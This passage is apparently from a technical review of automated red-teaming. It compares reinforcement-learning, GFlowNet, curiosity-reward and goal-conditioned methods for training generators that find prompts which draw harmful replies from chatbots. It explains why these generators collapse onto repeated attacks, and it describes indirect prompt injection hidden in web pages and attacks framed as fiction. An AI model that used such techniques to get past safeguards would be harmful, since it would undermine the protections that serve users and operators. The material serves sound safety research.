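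A method that took less compute also did about as well as reinforcement learning at α = 0.4. Perez and colleagues repeated the few-shot method with a 7-billion-parameter generator and a stronger preference for successful examples. It drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time with a Self-BLEU of only 33.7, although 36.1% of its questions were themselves offensive. None of the other methods came near the 42.3% that reinforcement learning reached.

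These rates, including the 3.7% success rate for untrained sampling, are a poor guide to later assistants because the Gopher chatbot had an opening text but no training to refuse or stay polite. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (August 2022) reported that models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The trade-off between success and variety remains more relevant, since it depends on how the generator is trained.

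### Other harms and longer conversations

Perez and colleagues also looked for failures other than offensive language, without using reinforcement learning. Among the replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from Gopher's training data. In a separate test with 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 replies contained a phone number. Some were real helplines given in the wrong context, and some were private numbers. A similar test for home addresses found a single address, apparently made up. Sampling from a generator with no extra training is enough to find failures as common as the copied text and phone numbers.

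The dialogue study also used a prompted generator, which read the whole conversation before writing each message. Conversations ran to as many as eight messages from each side. In one version, Perez and colleagues instructed the generator to provoke the chatbot subtly. In another, it started with one of the zero-shot questions, and in a third, its prompt included two example conversations from BAD in which the chatbot had often been offensive. The researchers sampled 4,000 conversations for each version and for a friendly control.

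In all three adversarial versions, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive when more offensive replies in a row came just before it. Perez and colleagues conclude that offensive replies lead to more of them, and that a system should end such conversations as early as possible. The first conclusion is plausible because language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. But some conversations are on topics more likely to draw offensive replies, so a long run of them could be a sign of the topic even if no reply influenced the next. Ending the conversation early makes sense in either case.

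These conversations show that some failures appear only after several messages, but they don't show whether a generator can learn to cause them. Perez and colleagues presented the whole approach as one technique among many.

### What the KL penalty asks for

The generator collapsed despite a penalty meant to prevent it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, which Ethan Perez co-wrote after leading the Gopher experiment, distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. The objective can specify the wrong distribution of outputs, or training can fail to reach the distribution it specifies.

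A short calculation shows why the objective specifies the reweighted reference model given earlier. Let R(x) be the average reward of prompt x over the target's possible replies. Training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)R(x)-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}.$$

Write the reweighted distribution as

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

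Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(x) = β log π\*(x) − β log π_ref(x) + β log Z. Putting this into J makes the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity, while *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same optimum by setting a derivative to zero. The result is much older than language models. Physicists call π\* a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

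In the Bayesian interpretation, π_ref is the prior belief about what a prompt should look like, and the reward is the evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, all the probability would go to the prompts with the highest reward, even if other prompts scored almost as high.

For any two prompts, Z cancels and the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x_1)-R(x_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

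When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the original ratio doesn't change. So if one successful kind of prompt crowds out others that the reference model wrote just as often, either that kind earned more reward or training did not reach the optimum.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because every prompt that the reference model could write keeps some probability. That is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. But an auditor who samples a thousand questions will almost certainly miss one whose probability has dropped to one in a million.

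### How far a difference in reward goes

In the Gopher experiment, dividing the loss by 1 − α shows that the penalty has a weight of β = α/(1 − α) relative to the reward. For α = 0.3, this is about 0.43. Take two questions that the supervised model is equally likely to write, one whose replies always score 0.99 and one whose replies always score 0.9. Their rewards are 4.61 and 2.30, so the ideal generator prefers the first by a factor of

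$$\exp\!\left(\frac{4.61-2.30}{0.43}\right)\approx 215.$$

The judge scores both replies as almost certainly offensive, and the questions are about equally useful for testing. The factor is 72 with α = 0.35 and 32 with α = 0.4.

Most of this comes from the logarithm in the reward. If the reward had been r itself, the difference between the two questions would have been 0.09 instead of 2.30, and at α = 0.3 the ideal generator would have preferred the first by a factor of only 1.23. But a smaller β would bring the problem back. In an example from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a reward difference of 0.1 with β = 0.001, a common setting elsewhere, produces a factor of about 10⁴³.

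The value of β is an idealisation for Gopher, because Perez and colleagues applied the penalty as a separate loss on the next-token probabilities. This loss pulls each token choice towards the reference model but ignores how an early token changes later penalties. They also rescaled the value function during training, which may have altered the balance between the two terms. The factor of 215 is therefore a guide to how strong the effect can be, and the actual preference may have been larger or smaller.

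The generator also collapsed onto a family of questions rather than a single one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) extends the analysis from individual outputs to strategies and again finds a Gibbs distribution at equilibrium. If 1% of the supervised model's questions were about invisibility and all had the same reward, and all other questions shared a lower one, then at α = 0.3 a reward advantage of about 2.5 would raise the invisibility questions' share to 78%. The judge would have to be very confident to produce that advantage, since even the collapsed generator drew an offensive reply less than half the time, and the reward for a reply with r = 0.99 is only 4.61.

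With the same invented numbers, the formula would give invisibility questions a share of about 30% at α = 0.4, yet the generator at that setting was nearly as diverse as the supervised model. Reward differences probably explain part of the collapse, but the change between α = 0.4 and 0.35 looks too abrupt for this simple version of the formula to explain.

The choice of reference model may also have contributed. The KL penalty kept the generator close to the supervised model, which was already less diverse than the original Gopher, so the penalty did not restore the lost diversity. The supervised model had learned from the 18,444 successful zero-shot questions. When Perez and colleagues sorted these questions into 100 clusters, one cluster was about escaping consequences and included questions about invisibility.

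### When training misses the optimum

Training can also favour one of two equally good prompts because it samples that prompt more often. For reward maximisation without a KL penalty, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives how the ratio between two outcomes changes over time:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

Here p is the probability of an outcome and a is its advantage. Two equally good prompts have the same advantage, but the more probable one gets larger updates because its advantage is multiplied by its probability.

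Suppose a generator chooses among three prompts. Two always succeed and start with probabilities of 2% and 1%, and the third always fails and starts at 97%. When the failing prompt has fallen to 10%, the equation puts the other two at about 85% and 5%. Their ratio has grown from 2:1 to about 16:1, even though both earn the same reward.

The optimum with a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 2 to 1, so the penalty counteracts this process. But its effect is weak when β is small, and training may stop before it matters. Random sampling adds to the problem. Perez and colleagues used batches of 16, and a question with a probability of 1% is missing from about 85% of such batches. Unlike in the three-prompt example, prompts in a real language model share weights. Rewarding one question about invisibility also makes similar questions more likely, so an early lead for one could spread to the others.

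Even unlimited training may not reach π\*, because a network with limited flexibility may have no setting of its weights that produces it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this case for rewards of 0 or 1. When β is small, the ideal generator covers nearly all the successful prompts and almost never writes one that fails. A network that can't do this can often lower the divergence more by writing a few prompts that reliably work than by covering many and including some failures. Lowering β then makes the generator narrower, even though the ideal distribution stays broad. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. It could apply to Gopher, since Perez and colleagues trained only 16 of its 80 layers, but they did not test whether training more layers would preserve more variety.

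### Changing what the generator aims for

One response is to choose rewards that make the ideal distribution broad. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good output and pick one good output z as an anchor. Every other output y above the threshold then receives

$$R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The correction increases the reward for rarer outputs by exactly the amount that makes all good outputs equally likely in π\*. For the Gopher generator, this would remove the factor of 215 between replies scoring 0.9 and 0.99, as long as both were above the threshold. It would not necessarily get rid of the invisibility questions, because when every good question is equally likely, an idea with many wordings still gets a large share of the probability.

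Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which sample prompts in proportion to their reward, also change the distribution that training aims for, but they can fail to reach it. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models* (2024) found it difficult to tune them to be both effective and diverse, so it added a second stage that fine-tuned the original language model on the successful prompts collected in the first. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that GFlowNets are still prone to collapse in red-teaming, and that unstable rewards make the problem worse. Novelty rewards instead lower the reward during training for prompts that resemble earlier ones.

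## Curiosity rewards for prompts not tried before

Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes give an agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, a technique known as curiosity-driven exploration. Hong and colleagues applied it to red-teaming in 2024. They argue that the standard objective doesn't reward a new prompt more than an old one. A generator can stay random and close to the reference model while it keeps writing the same few successful prompts.

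Their objective adds three terms to the judge's score and the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x|z)+\lambda_B B_{\mathrm{words}}(x)+\lambda_C B_{\mathrm{meaning}}(x)\big].$$

The term −λ_E log π(x|z) is an *entropy bonus*. It keeps the generator random by paying more for prompts that the generator is less likely to write. The two novelty rewards compare x with an archive 𝒳 of all the prompts written so far in training:

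$$B_{\mathrm{words}}(x)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{n}\mathrm{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal X}(x,n),\qquad B_{\mathrm{meaning}}(x)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big).$$

SelfBLEU detects copied wording by comparing the prompt's n-word sequences with those in the archive, and K is the number of sequence lengths. A separate model computes the embedding φ(x), a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The cosine is close to 1 for two sentences with the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so it detects rewording that SelfBLEU can miss. Hong and colleagues write the terms as plain sums but describe them as bounded between 0 and 1, which requires averages.

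They set both novelty weights to 1, the entropy weight λ_E to 0.01 and the KL weight β to 0.001. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty both contain log π, so one can combine them. Without the novelty rewards, the ideal generator is then

$$\pi^*(x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar R(x)}{\beta+\lambda_E}\right).$$

With these weights, the exponent on π_ref is 1/11. If two prompts are equally successful but the reference model is a thousand times more likely to write the first, the ideal generator is less than twice as likely to write it. The entropy bonus therefore removes most of the reference model's influence, including its bias toward natural text. Hong and colleagues added a penalty from a gibberish detector for the experiments with chatbot-style instructions.

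### Why randomness does not produce novelty

Suppose a generator samples uniformly from 100 unrelated prompts that all work. Each has a probability of 1%, so with an entropy coefficient of 0.01, each earns a bonus of 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.046. A prompt earns the same bonus the hundredth time it is sampled as it did the first time. After 10,000 samples, the auditor still has only 100 prompts. Finding another 100 would raise the bonus by only about 0.007.

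The novelty rewards depend on what the generator has already written. An exact copy of an old prompt overlaps completely with the archive, which lowers the reward by nearly the full point that a successful attack adds. The embedding term penalises exact copies much less. If the 100 prompts are equally common in the archive and unrelated in meaning, the average similarity for any of them is about 0.01. Because the term averages over the archive, it penalises a prompt similar to most of the archive far more than a copy of one prompt among many.

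Hong and colleagues tested the alternatives on a simple task. The generator received the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens. The target, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, then continued the text. A classifier trained to detect hate speech scored the continuation.

- **KL weight.** No value of β that they tried matched the curiosity method on both success and diversity.
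- **Temperature.** This setting controls how randomly the generator picks tokens. Raising it from 0.7 to as much as 2.0 increased diversity, but far less than the novelty rewards did at 0.7.
- **Entropy bonus alone.** It slightly improved the success rate and the diversity of meaning, and had no effect on word overlap.
- **Novelty rewards.** Both increased diversity. The word-overlap reward improved diversity of meaning as well as of wording.
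- **All three terms.** This combination was the most diverse, with a success rate similar to the others.

These results support the claim that a record of past prompts has an effect that randomness does not. They are weaker evidence of wider coverage, because diversity was measured with SelfBLEU and embedding distance, which the novelty rewards train the generator to improve. A generator can improve on both by changing its wording and topics without finding a new weakness in the target.

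### Results on chatbots

Hong and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as the generator in every experiment and trained it with PPO. In the main experiments, they ran each method with three random seeds. Besides the film-review task, they attacked two models trained to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly-v2-7B. For these two models, the generator read three ordinary instructions from a public dataset and wrote a fourth.

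On film reviews, the curiosity method drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with more varied prompts. On the two instruction-following models, its prompts were more varied and also drew more toxic replies. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful prompts were harder to find for these models, so exploration helped to find them as well as to vary them. Some of the successful prompts for Dolly were unfinished sentences, which Dolly tended to continue as if it had written them.

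The largest differences appeared on two other targets, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Out of 120,000 prompts per target, the curiosity method found around 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity. On GPT-3.5, ordinary reinforcement learning found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts in four runs. Two of those runs found successful prompts and kept repeating them, while the other two kept producing varied prompts, hardly any of which succeeded. Two prompts count as different if they differ in any character, so the 50,000 prompts may contain far fewer distinct ideas.

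### The 196 prompts that "broke" LLaMA2

Hong and colleagues also attacked LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model that Meta had trained extensively to avoid toxic replies. Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. Using the same kind of classifier as Meta, Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that "elicited toxic responses". They print 14 of them with the replies and scores. Four are typical:

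| Subject of the prompt | Gist of the reply | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| How to tell whether a cat is a good friend | Cats can't be friends with humans | 98.7% |
| A muddled request about dating a group of children | This isn't possible, because children can't consent | 96.5% |
| What it would be like to be a doctor | Becoming a doctor isn't realistic for a language model | 94% |
| The best time playing college football | College football is not a real or safe sport | 51% |

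All 14 replies are polite and several are absurd, but none is toxic. The reply about dating children is a proper refusal. Perhaps the worst is the claim that a Chinese cook has no personal life or experiences, which could offend someone, though it reads as more confused than contemptuous.

The target's system prompt probably contributed. It instructed LLaMA2 to explain why if a question made no sense, and the generator's odd questions often led to such explanations. Many of the replies describe a person or animal as "not capable" of something. The classifier was trained to detect implicit hate speech, so it may have learned to associate such wording with insults to a group. If so, the generator could get rewarded just for finding questions that triggered the wording.

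So 196 is the number of replies the classifier flagged, not the number that were toxic. The true number could be close to zero, since Hong and colleagues chose these examples to print, though the other 182 may include some real failures. If the run produced 40,000 prompts, like the experiments whose setup it copied, about 0.5% of the replies were flagged. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200 would flag that many even with an untrained generator, and training rewards the generator for prompts that cause such mistakes.

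A pilot study with people doesn't establish the claim either. Sixteen participants wrote 100 prompts for LLaMA2, and none drew a reply that scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence for the strength of automation. But even if people succeeded 0.5% of the time, about 60% of studies with 100 prompts would record no successes. The participants were also trying to get toxic replies, so they had no reason to ask about cats.

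The judge made mistakes on other targets too. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 check replies from Dolly that the main classifier had scored, counting anything impolite as toxic. According to their table, both models called 23.6% of the replies toxic, and the classifier alone flagged another 20.9%, so GPT-4 agreed with only 53% of the classifier's flags. The paper reports a precision of 71% and a recall of 94%, and describes these as near one. Those figures match the table only if they are calculated for harmless replies rather than toxic ones. The classifier's scores did correlate strongly with those of two other toxicity classifiers, but one of those later flagged the polite replies from LLaMA2.

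The same classifier scored all the reinforcement learning methods on each target, so the comparison between them may still hold. But a method that explores more widely could also find more of the classifier's mistakes, and the GPT-4 check can't show whether this happened because it combined the replies from all the methods.

### A reward that depends on an unseen archive

The generator doesn't receive the archive as input, so it can't predict how a prompt's reward will change. In an invented example, two unrelated prompts, A and B, succeed 90% and 70% of the time. The embedding reward is the only novelty reward, so each prompt's penalty equals its share of the archive. Without this penalty, training would settle on A alone. With it, if the generator starts by writing only A, A soon earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while B would earn 0.7. The reward then favours B until the archive is 60% A and 40% B,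 where both earn 0.3.

A policy that could read the archive of past prompts could immediately choose a prompt worth writing next. The generator can't see the archive, so it adjusts only after a repeated prompt has scored badly for a while. The critic sees the same text as the generator, so it also lags and keeps predicting the prompt's old reward. The new scores fall below those predictions, which helps push the generator away from the prompt, but the speed depends on the training settings rather than on what the archive contains. Showing the generator the whole archive would not have been practical, because 40,000 prompts of 20 tokens each come to 800,000 tokens, and GPT-2's context window holds 1,024.

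The 60–40 split doesn't necessarily describe the generator, because one that wrote only A for a time and then only B could fill the archive in the same proportions. Hong and colleagues measured success and diversity over all the prompts written during training. That makes sense if the aim is to collect test cases, but it doesn't show whether the final generator was diverse.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

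Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, left novelty out of the reward. They trained the generator as a GFlowNet, so that the probability of each prompt should be proportional to

$$R_{\mathrm{GFN}}(x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log r(x,y)\big]\Big)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where r is the judge's probability that the reply is harmful, and β and γ set the balance between harm and naturalness. The training loss for a prompt is

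$$\big(\log Z+\log\pi_\theta(x)-\log R_{\mathrm{GFN}}(x)\big)^2,$$

where training also has to learn Z, the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only when π_θ(x) = R_GFN(x)/Z.

Suppose two prompts have rewards of 2 and 1, so Z is 3 and the right probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. A generator that writes them 90% and 10% of the time has a loss of 0.09 on the first and 1.45 on the second. Training on the second prompt therefore raises its probability sharply. The loss also works for prompts that the current generator didn't write, so Lee and colleagues could store old prompts in a *replay buffer* and keep training on them, whereas PPO learns only from recent ones.

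In this version, the reward includes the reference model's probability. With γ = 1, the target distribution has the same form as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective and keeps its bias towards prompts to which the reference model assigns high probability. The main advantage is a better way to reach that distribution.

One example shows why GFlowNets are hard to tune. Two grammatical prompts had similar harm scores, but the naturalness part of their rewards differed by a factor of more than 10²⁴. In the second stage, a fresh model learns to imitate the successful prompts. This avoids the problem by giving equal weight to every prompt that passed a threshold for each part of the reward.

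To compare the methods, they trained generators against Gemma-2b-it, a small chatbot from Google, and then tried the prompts on ten other models. The safety classifier Llama Guard was the judge. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method with a KL penalty.

| Method | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% on nine, 90.81% on one |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% on all ten |
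| GFlowNet only | 11.57% | 4.48% to 43.64% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.16% | 22.94% to 77.16% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on the training target, but its prompts were almost identical and mostly useless against other targets. The second stage made a large difference to the GFlowNet. With LLaMA2-7b-chat as the target, it took only two hours, after a first stage of nearly 42 hours. PPO with novelty rewards took over four days.

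The novelty method also failed on LLaMA2-7b-chat, the target of the disputed 196 prompts. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it produced no prompt good enough to save at any point in training, so the problem was not just a poor final generator. This fits the view that most of the 196 were classifier errors, but it isn't conclusive, because Lee and colleagues were testing a rival method with a different judge. Their result also shows a weakness in adding novelty to the judge's score. If no prompt succeeds, novelty is almost the only part of the reward that varies, so the generator learns to write new prompts that don't work. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to tune the novelty weights to prevent this.

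Kwon and colleagues blame some of the instability of GFlowNets on the need to learn Z, and remove that need by comparing two prompts at a time:

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_1)}{\pi_\theta(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2.$$

Comparing pairs of prompts cancels the normalizing constant Z without changing the optimum. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference might be noise, and gives no reward to prompts whose least likely tokens are too improbable under the reference model. This filter is meant to exclude gibberish, which toxicity classifiers sometimes score at 0.2 or 0.3. The method found 134 unique attacks with a 92% success rate, compared with 17 unique attacks for an ordinary GFlowNet.

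### Naming the kind of attack in the instruction

One can also define diversity in advance. Wang and colleagues argue that prompts can differ in wording and embedding while using the same strategy for the same kind of harm. Their Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming sorts prompts into a grid with 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of attack, such as role play or technical jargon, which makes 154 cells. In each round, the instruction names a category c and a style s, and the reward is

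$$r(c,s,x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[p(c|x,y)\;p(s|x)\;r(x,y)\big].$$

The reward is the product of the judges' probabilities that the prompt and reply belong to category c, that the prompt has style s, and that the reply is unsafe (r). If r is 0.9 and the other two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. It is almost zero if the prompt belongs to a different combination of category and style, so a generator that repeats one trick is rewarded only when the instruction calls for it. Unlike Hong and colleagues' archive, the instruction is visible to the generator, so the generator has information about which kind of novelty will be rewarded.

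Wang and colleagues trained four generators with the GFlowNet loss, each responsible for some of the styles, and kept a separate replay buffer for every cell of the grid. On three chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the prompts filled 96% to 98% of its cells. An ordinary GFlowNet filled 74% to 80%, and REINFORCE filled 58% to 68%.

A cell can be filled without a successful attack, so the sum of each cell's best harm score is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B, this sum was 102 out of a possible 154, compared with 80 for the GFlowNet. When Wang and colleagues relabelled the styles with a different judge, the scores fell to 96 and 72.

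Much of the coverage came from the instructions. Before any reinforcement learning, a generator fine-tuned to follow them already filled 75% of the grid on Llama-3.1-8B, about as much as the GFlowNet after training. The comparison also favours Wang and colleagues' method, because it trained on the grid used for the evaluation and the other methods did not. A grid suits an auditor who has to report on known categories, but it gives no reason to look for failures outside them. Wang and colleagues leave open how much the results depend on the choice of categories, and they did not test Hong and colleagues' method directly.

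### Retraining the target between rounds

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, change the target instead of the reward. They train a GFlowNet generator, collect its successful prompts and have the target write refusals to them. They fine-tune the target on those refusals so that the known attacks stop working, then reset the generator to its original weights, empty its replay buffer and start again. After several rounds, usually five, they train a final generator to imitate the prompts from every round.

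Fine-tuning the target now stores the record of past attacks in its weights. The generator doesn't have access to this record either, but the target stays fixed within each round, and a new generator has no outdated behaviour to unlearn. The fine-tuning added 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of generator training. The variety of prompts levelled off after five rounds.

Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the original target on the prompts from each method, then attacked every copy with every method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts. The 31.28% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points over three runs. Yun and colleagues describe the difference as a gain of more than 400 times, but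 this ratio compares two attackers facing different copies, and it cannot be calculated for Llama-3.2-3B, where the smaller rate was zero. The averages over four targets, 28% and 0.24%, are a better summary, and they suggest that Active Attacks found weaknesses that the GFlowNet missed.

Against the original targets, Active Attacks was a little less effective than the GFlowNet, averaging 89% compared with 97%. Hong and colleagues' approach did better in Yun and colleagues' tests than in Lee and colleagues' tests, but was unreliable. On Gemma-3-4b, the average and spread of its three runs are consistent with two runs succeeding almost every time and one never succeeding. Yun and colleagues used only the embedding form of the novelty reward, so they did not repeat the original method exactly.

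They also found that embedding distance could be high when nearly all the prompts belonged to one category of harm. In their examples, the GFlowNet repeatedly generated prompts about how to find out where someone lives, and the novelty method repeatedly generated prompts about weaknesses in computer networks. So they also used Llama Guard to classify the prompts and measured how often two prompts fell into different categories. Active Attacks did best on this measure, and its prompts covered 6 of the 11 categories.

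Some of those categories may reflect the judge's mistakes more than the target's weaknesses. One attack listed as successful is a plain question about the treatment for tetanus. The target answered with standard medical information, which Llama Guard classified as unsafe specialised advice. As fine-tuning removes the target's real weaknesses, mistakes like this could make up a growing share of the remaining rewards. The next round of fine-tuning would then teach the target to refuse ordinary medical questions. Yun and colleagues found no loss of performance on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

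## Separate goals, separate rewards and a record of past attempts

Someone has to choose the 154 cells in the grid that Wang and colleagues used in 2025. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried a more open-ended approach in late 2024. They had a language model write thousands of goals, each with its own test of success, and trained one generator to pursue whichever goal it received.

An ordinary language model can generate the goals without training, because they only have to be varied. Reinforcement learning is then needed only to find prompts that achieve them. A later ablation by Wang and colleagues supports telling the generator what to aim for. Versions of their method that named a category and style in the instruction covered more of the grid than a version that only stored prompts by cell, even when the category and style were assigned at random.

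### From a goal to a yes/no question

To get goals, Beutel and colleagues gave a language model a few examples and asked for 200 more like them. Each example is a pair, with an instruction for the generator and a criterion for the judge. In one pair, the instruction is to persuade the user to do daily exercise, and the criterion is that the reply "urges daily exercise". Training on this goal works as follows:

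1. The generator reads the instruction and an example attack, which is one sentence telling any AI that reads it to persuade the user to exercise daily.
2. It writes an attack of its own.
3. The training program inserts the attack into a web page, which the target reads while answering an unrelated request.
4. The judge, another language model, reads the target's reply and answers the question of whether the text urges daily exercise. The success reward is the probability that the judge assigns to "yes".

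Beutel and colleagues call this a *rule-based reward*, a term from earlier work in which a language model checked replies against written rules. Researchers can add a goal just by writing a new question, without collecting data and training another classifier.

They also converted existing data into goals. Anthropic had published conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a chatbot, and a language model turned each opening request into an instruction and a criterion. It had to write specific criteria, such as "explains in detail how to embezzle money", rather than a general one about explaining a crime. With the general criterion, the generator could earn the reward for every goal by getting help with the same crime.

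### Why a toxicity classifier can't score prompt injection

The exercise goal is an example of *indirect prompt injection*, in which a third party hides instructions in text that the target reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or the output of a tool. If the user asked for a summary of a page about tax and the reply recommends daily exercise, the target has followed instructions hidden in the page.

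A toxicity classifier would give that reply a score near zero, because nothing about exercise is offensive. Training the classifier on more data wouldn't help much, because whether the reply is a failure depends on who asked for it. The same sentence is a good answer when the user has asked how to get fit.

The judge's question doesn't fully capture this either, because it covers only whether the reply urges exercise. A request for fitness advice could therefore produce a false success. Beutel and colleagues asked for goals that were "fairly random and irrelevant", which makes such coincidences rare.

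### Four terms multiplied together

The full reward is

$$R=R_{\mathrm{success}}\times R_{\mathrm{example}}\times R_{\mathrm{div}}\times R_{\mathrm{len}}.$$

| Term | What earns a high value | Attempts it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| R_success | The judge finds that the attack achieved the goal | All |
| R_example | The attack is close in meaning to the example attack | The first |
| R_div | The attack differs from earlier attempts at the same goal | All after the first |
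| R_len | The attack is short | All |

For prompt injection, R_success is the judge's probability of "yes". For unsafe content, it is the average of that probability and a score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for harmful text.

The example term is 1/(1 + exp(−10(c − 0.75))), where c is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attack and the example. A similarity of 0.75 gives 0.5, and 0.85 gives 0.73. The examples vary from goal to goal, so a generator that stays near them can't write the same attack for every goal. The example rarely works unchanged, and the generator is also instructed to write something different from it.

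Beutel and colleagues added the length term because they found that the generator could make its attacks look more diverse by adding arbitrary text. They also wanted short attacks because real people are more likely to come up with them. The penalty never reduces the reward by more than about half.

Multiplying the scores stops the generator from neglecting one aim in favour of another. Suppose it can repeat an attack with a success score of 0.9 and a diversity score of 0.1, or try a new one that scores 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.09 and 0.45, so the new attack gets the higher reward. A new attack that also scores 0.9 for diversity but never works gets nothing. If the scores were added instead, it would get 0.9, almost as much as the 1.0 for the repeated attack. Curiosity rewards had this weakness in Lee and colleagues' tests. However, when no attack works, multiplying makes every reward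 zero, so the generator can't learn from differences in diversity either.

### Different goals, same trick

Varied goals don't guarantee varied attacks. Beutel and colleagues give two attacks on unrelated harmful subjects that both ask for a satirical opinion piece with the same kind of headline. An auditor who had seen the first would learn little from the second.

In Tava's experiments, a reward for success alone strongly encouraged this. The three generators received a separate harmful request each time, and their instructions didn't suggest a strategy. An automatic labeller sorted the successful attacks by type. The share that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% at the start of training to 63% at the end.

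The target was also learning to refuse during those runs, which could have left the generators with fewer attacks that still worked. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by training another generator against a target that never changed. After 12 updates, it had kept 50% of its original diversity, compared with 89% for a generator facing a changing target. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. Diversity can therefore fall even when the target stays the same. A changing target may delay the loss, but Tava ran each condition only once, and the two runs had already diverged before the target was first updated.

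By the end of the run with the changing target, about 85% of the attacks opened with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. With these figures, the average success rate is about 0.605 and the standard deviation 0.49, so under GRPO the other attacks have an average advantage of

$$\frac{0.52-0.605}{0.49}\approx-0.17.$$

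This calculation is rough because GRPO compares attacks within each request, but Tava recorded values between −0.12 and −0.18 slightly earlier in the run. Training was making these attacks less likely even though they worked about half the time.

### Several attempts in one context

To encourage different attacks on the same goal, Beutel and colleagues let the generator make several attempts in a row. After each attempt, the generator is told whether the attack succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, and is asked for a new one. The earlier attacks and messages stay in its context. Training used five attempts per goal.

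The target receives each attack separately, without the earlier ones, so this isn't a conversation with the target, though it looks like one. The generator receives each attack's score but not the target's reply. In the message, any success score above 0.1 counts as a success, although the score itself is also included.

Beutel and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so each attempt earns only its own reward. The generator therefore gains nothing from an attempt that only makes later ones easier, such as a harmless question about the system prompt. They did this to keep the experiments simple, and they suggest planning across attempts as future work.

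### Comparing style without the goal

The simplest diversity reward, one minus the similarity between the new attack and the closest earlier one, would have two problems. All the attempts in a sequence have the same goal, so their embeddings have a lot in common however much the approach varies. The generator could also increase this reward by drifting away from the goal.

Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the goal's content before comparing. They take the embeddings of all the example attacks in the training batch and use a QR decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, to find a set of perpendicular directions that spans them. With these directions as the columns of a matrix Q, the part of an attack's embedding φ(p) that lies in the goal directions is φ(p)P, and the remainder counts as style:

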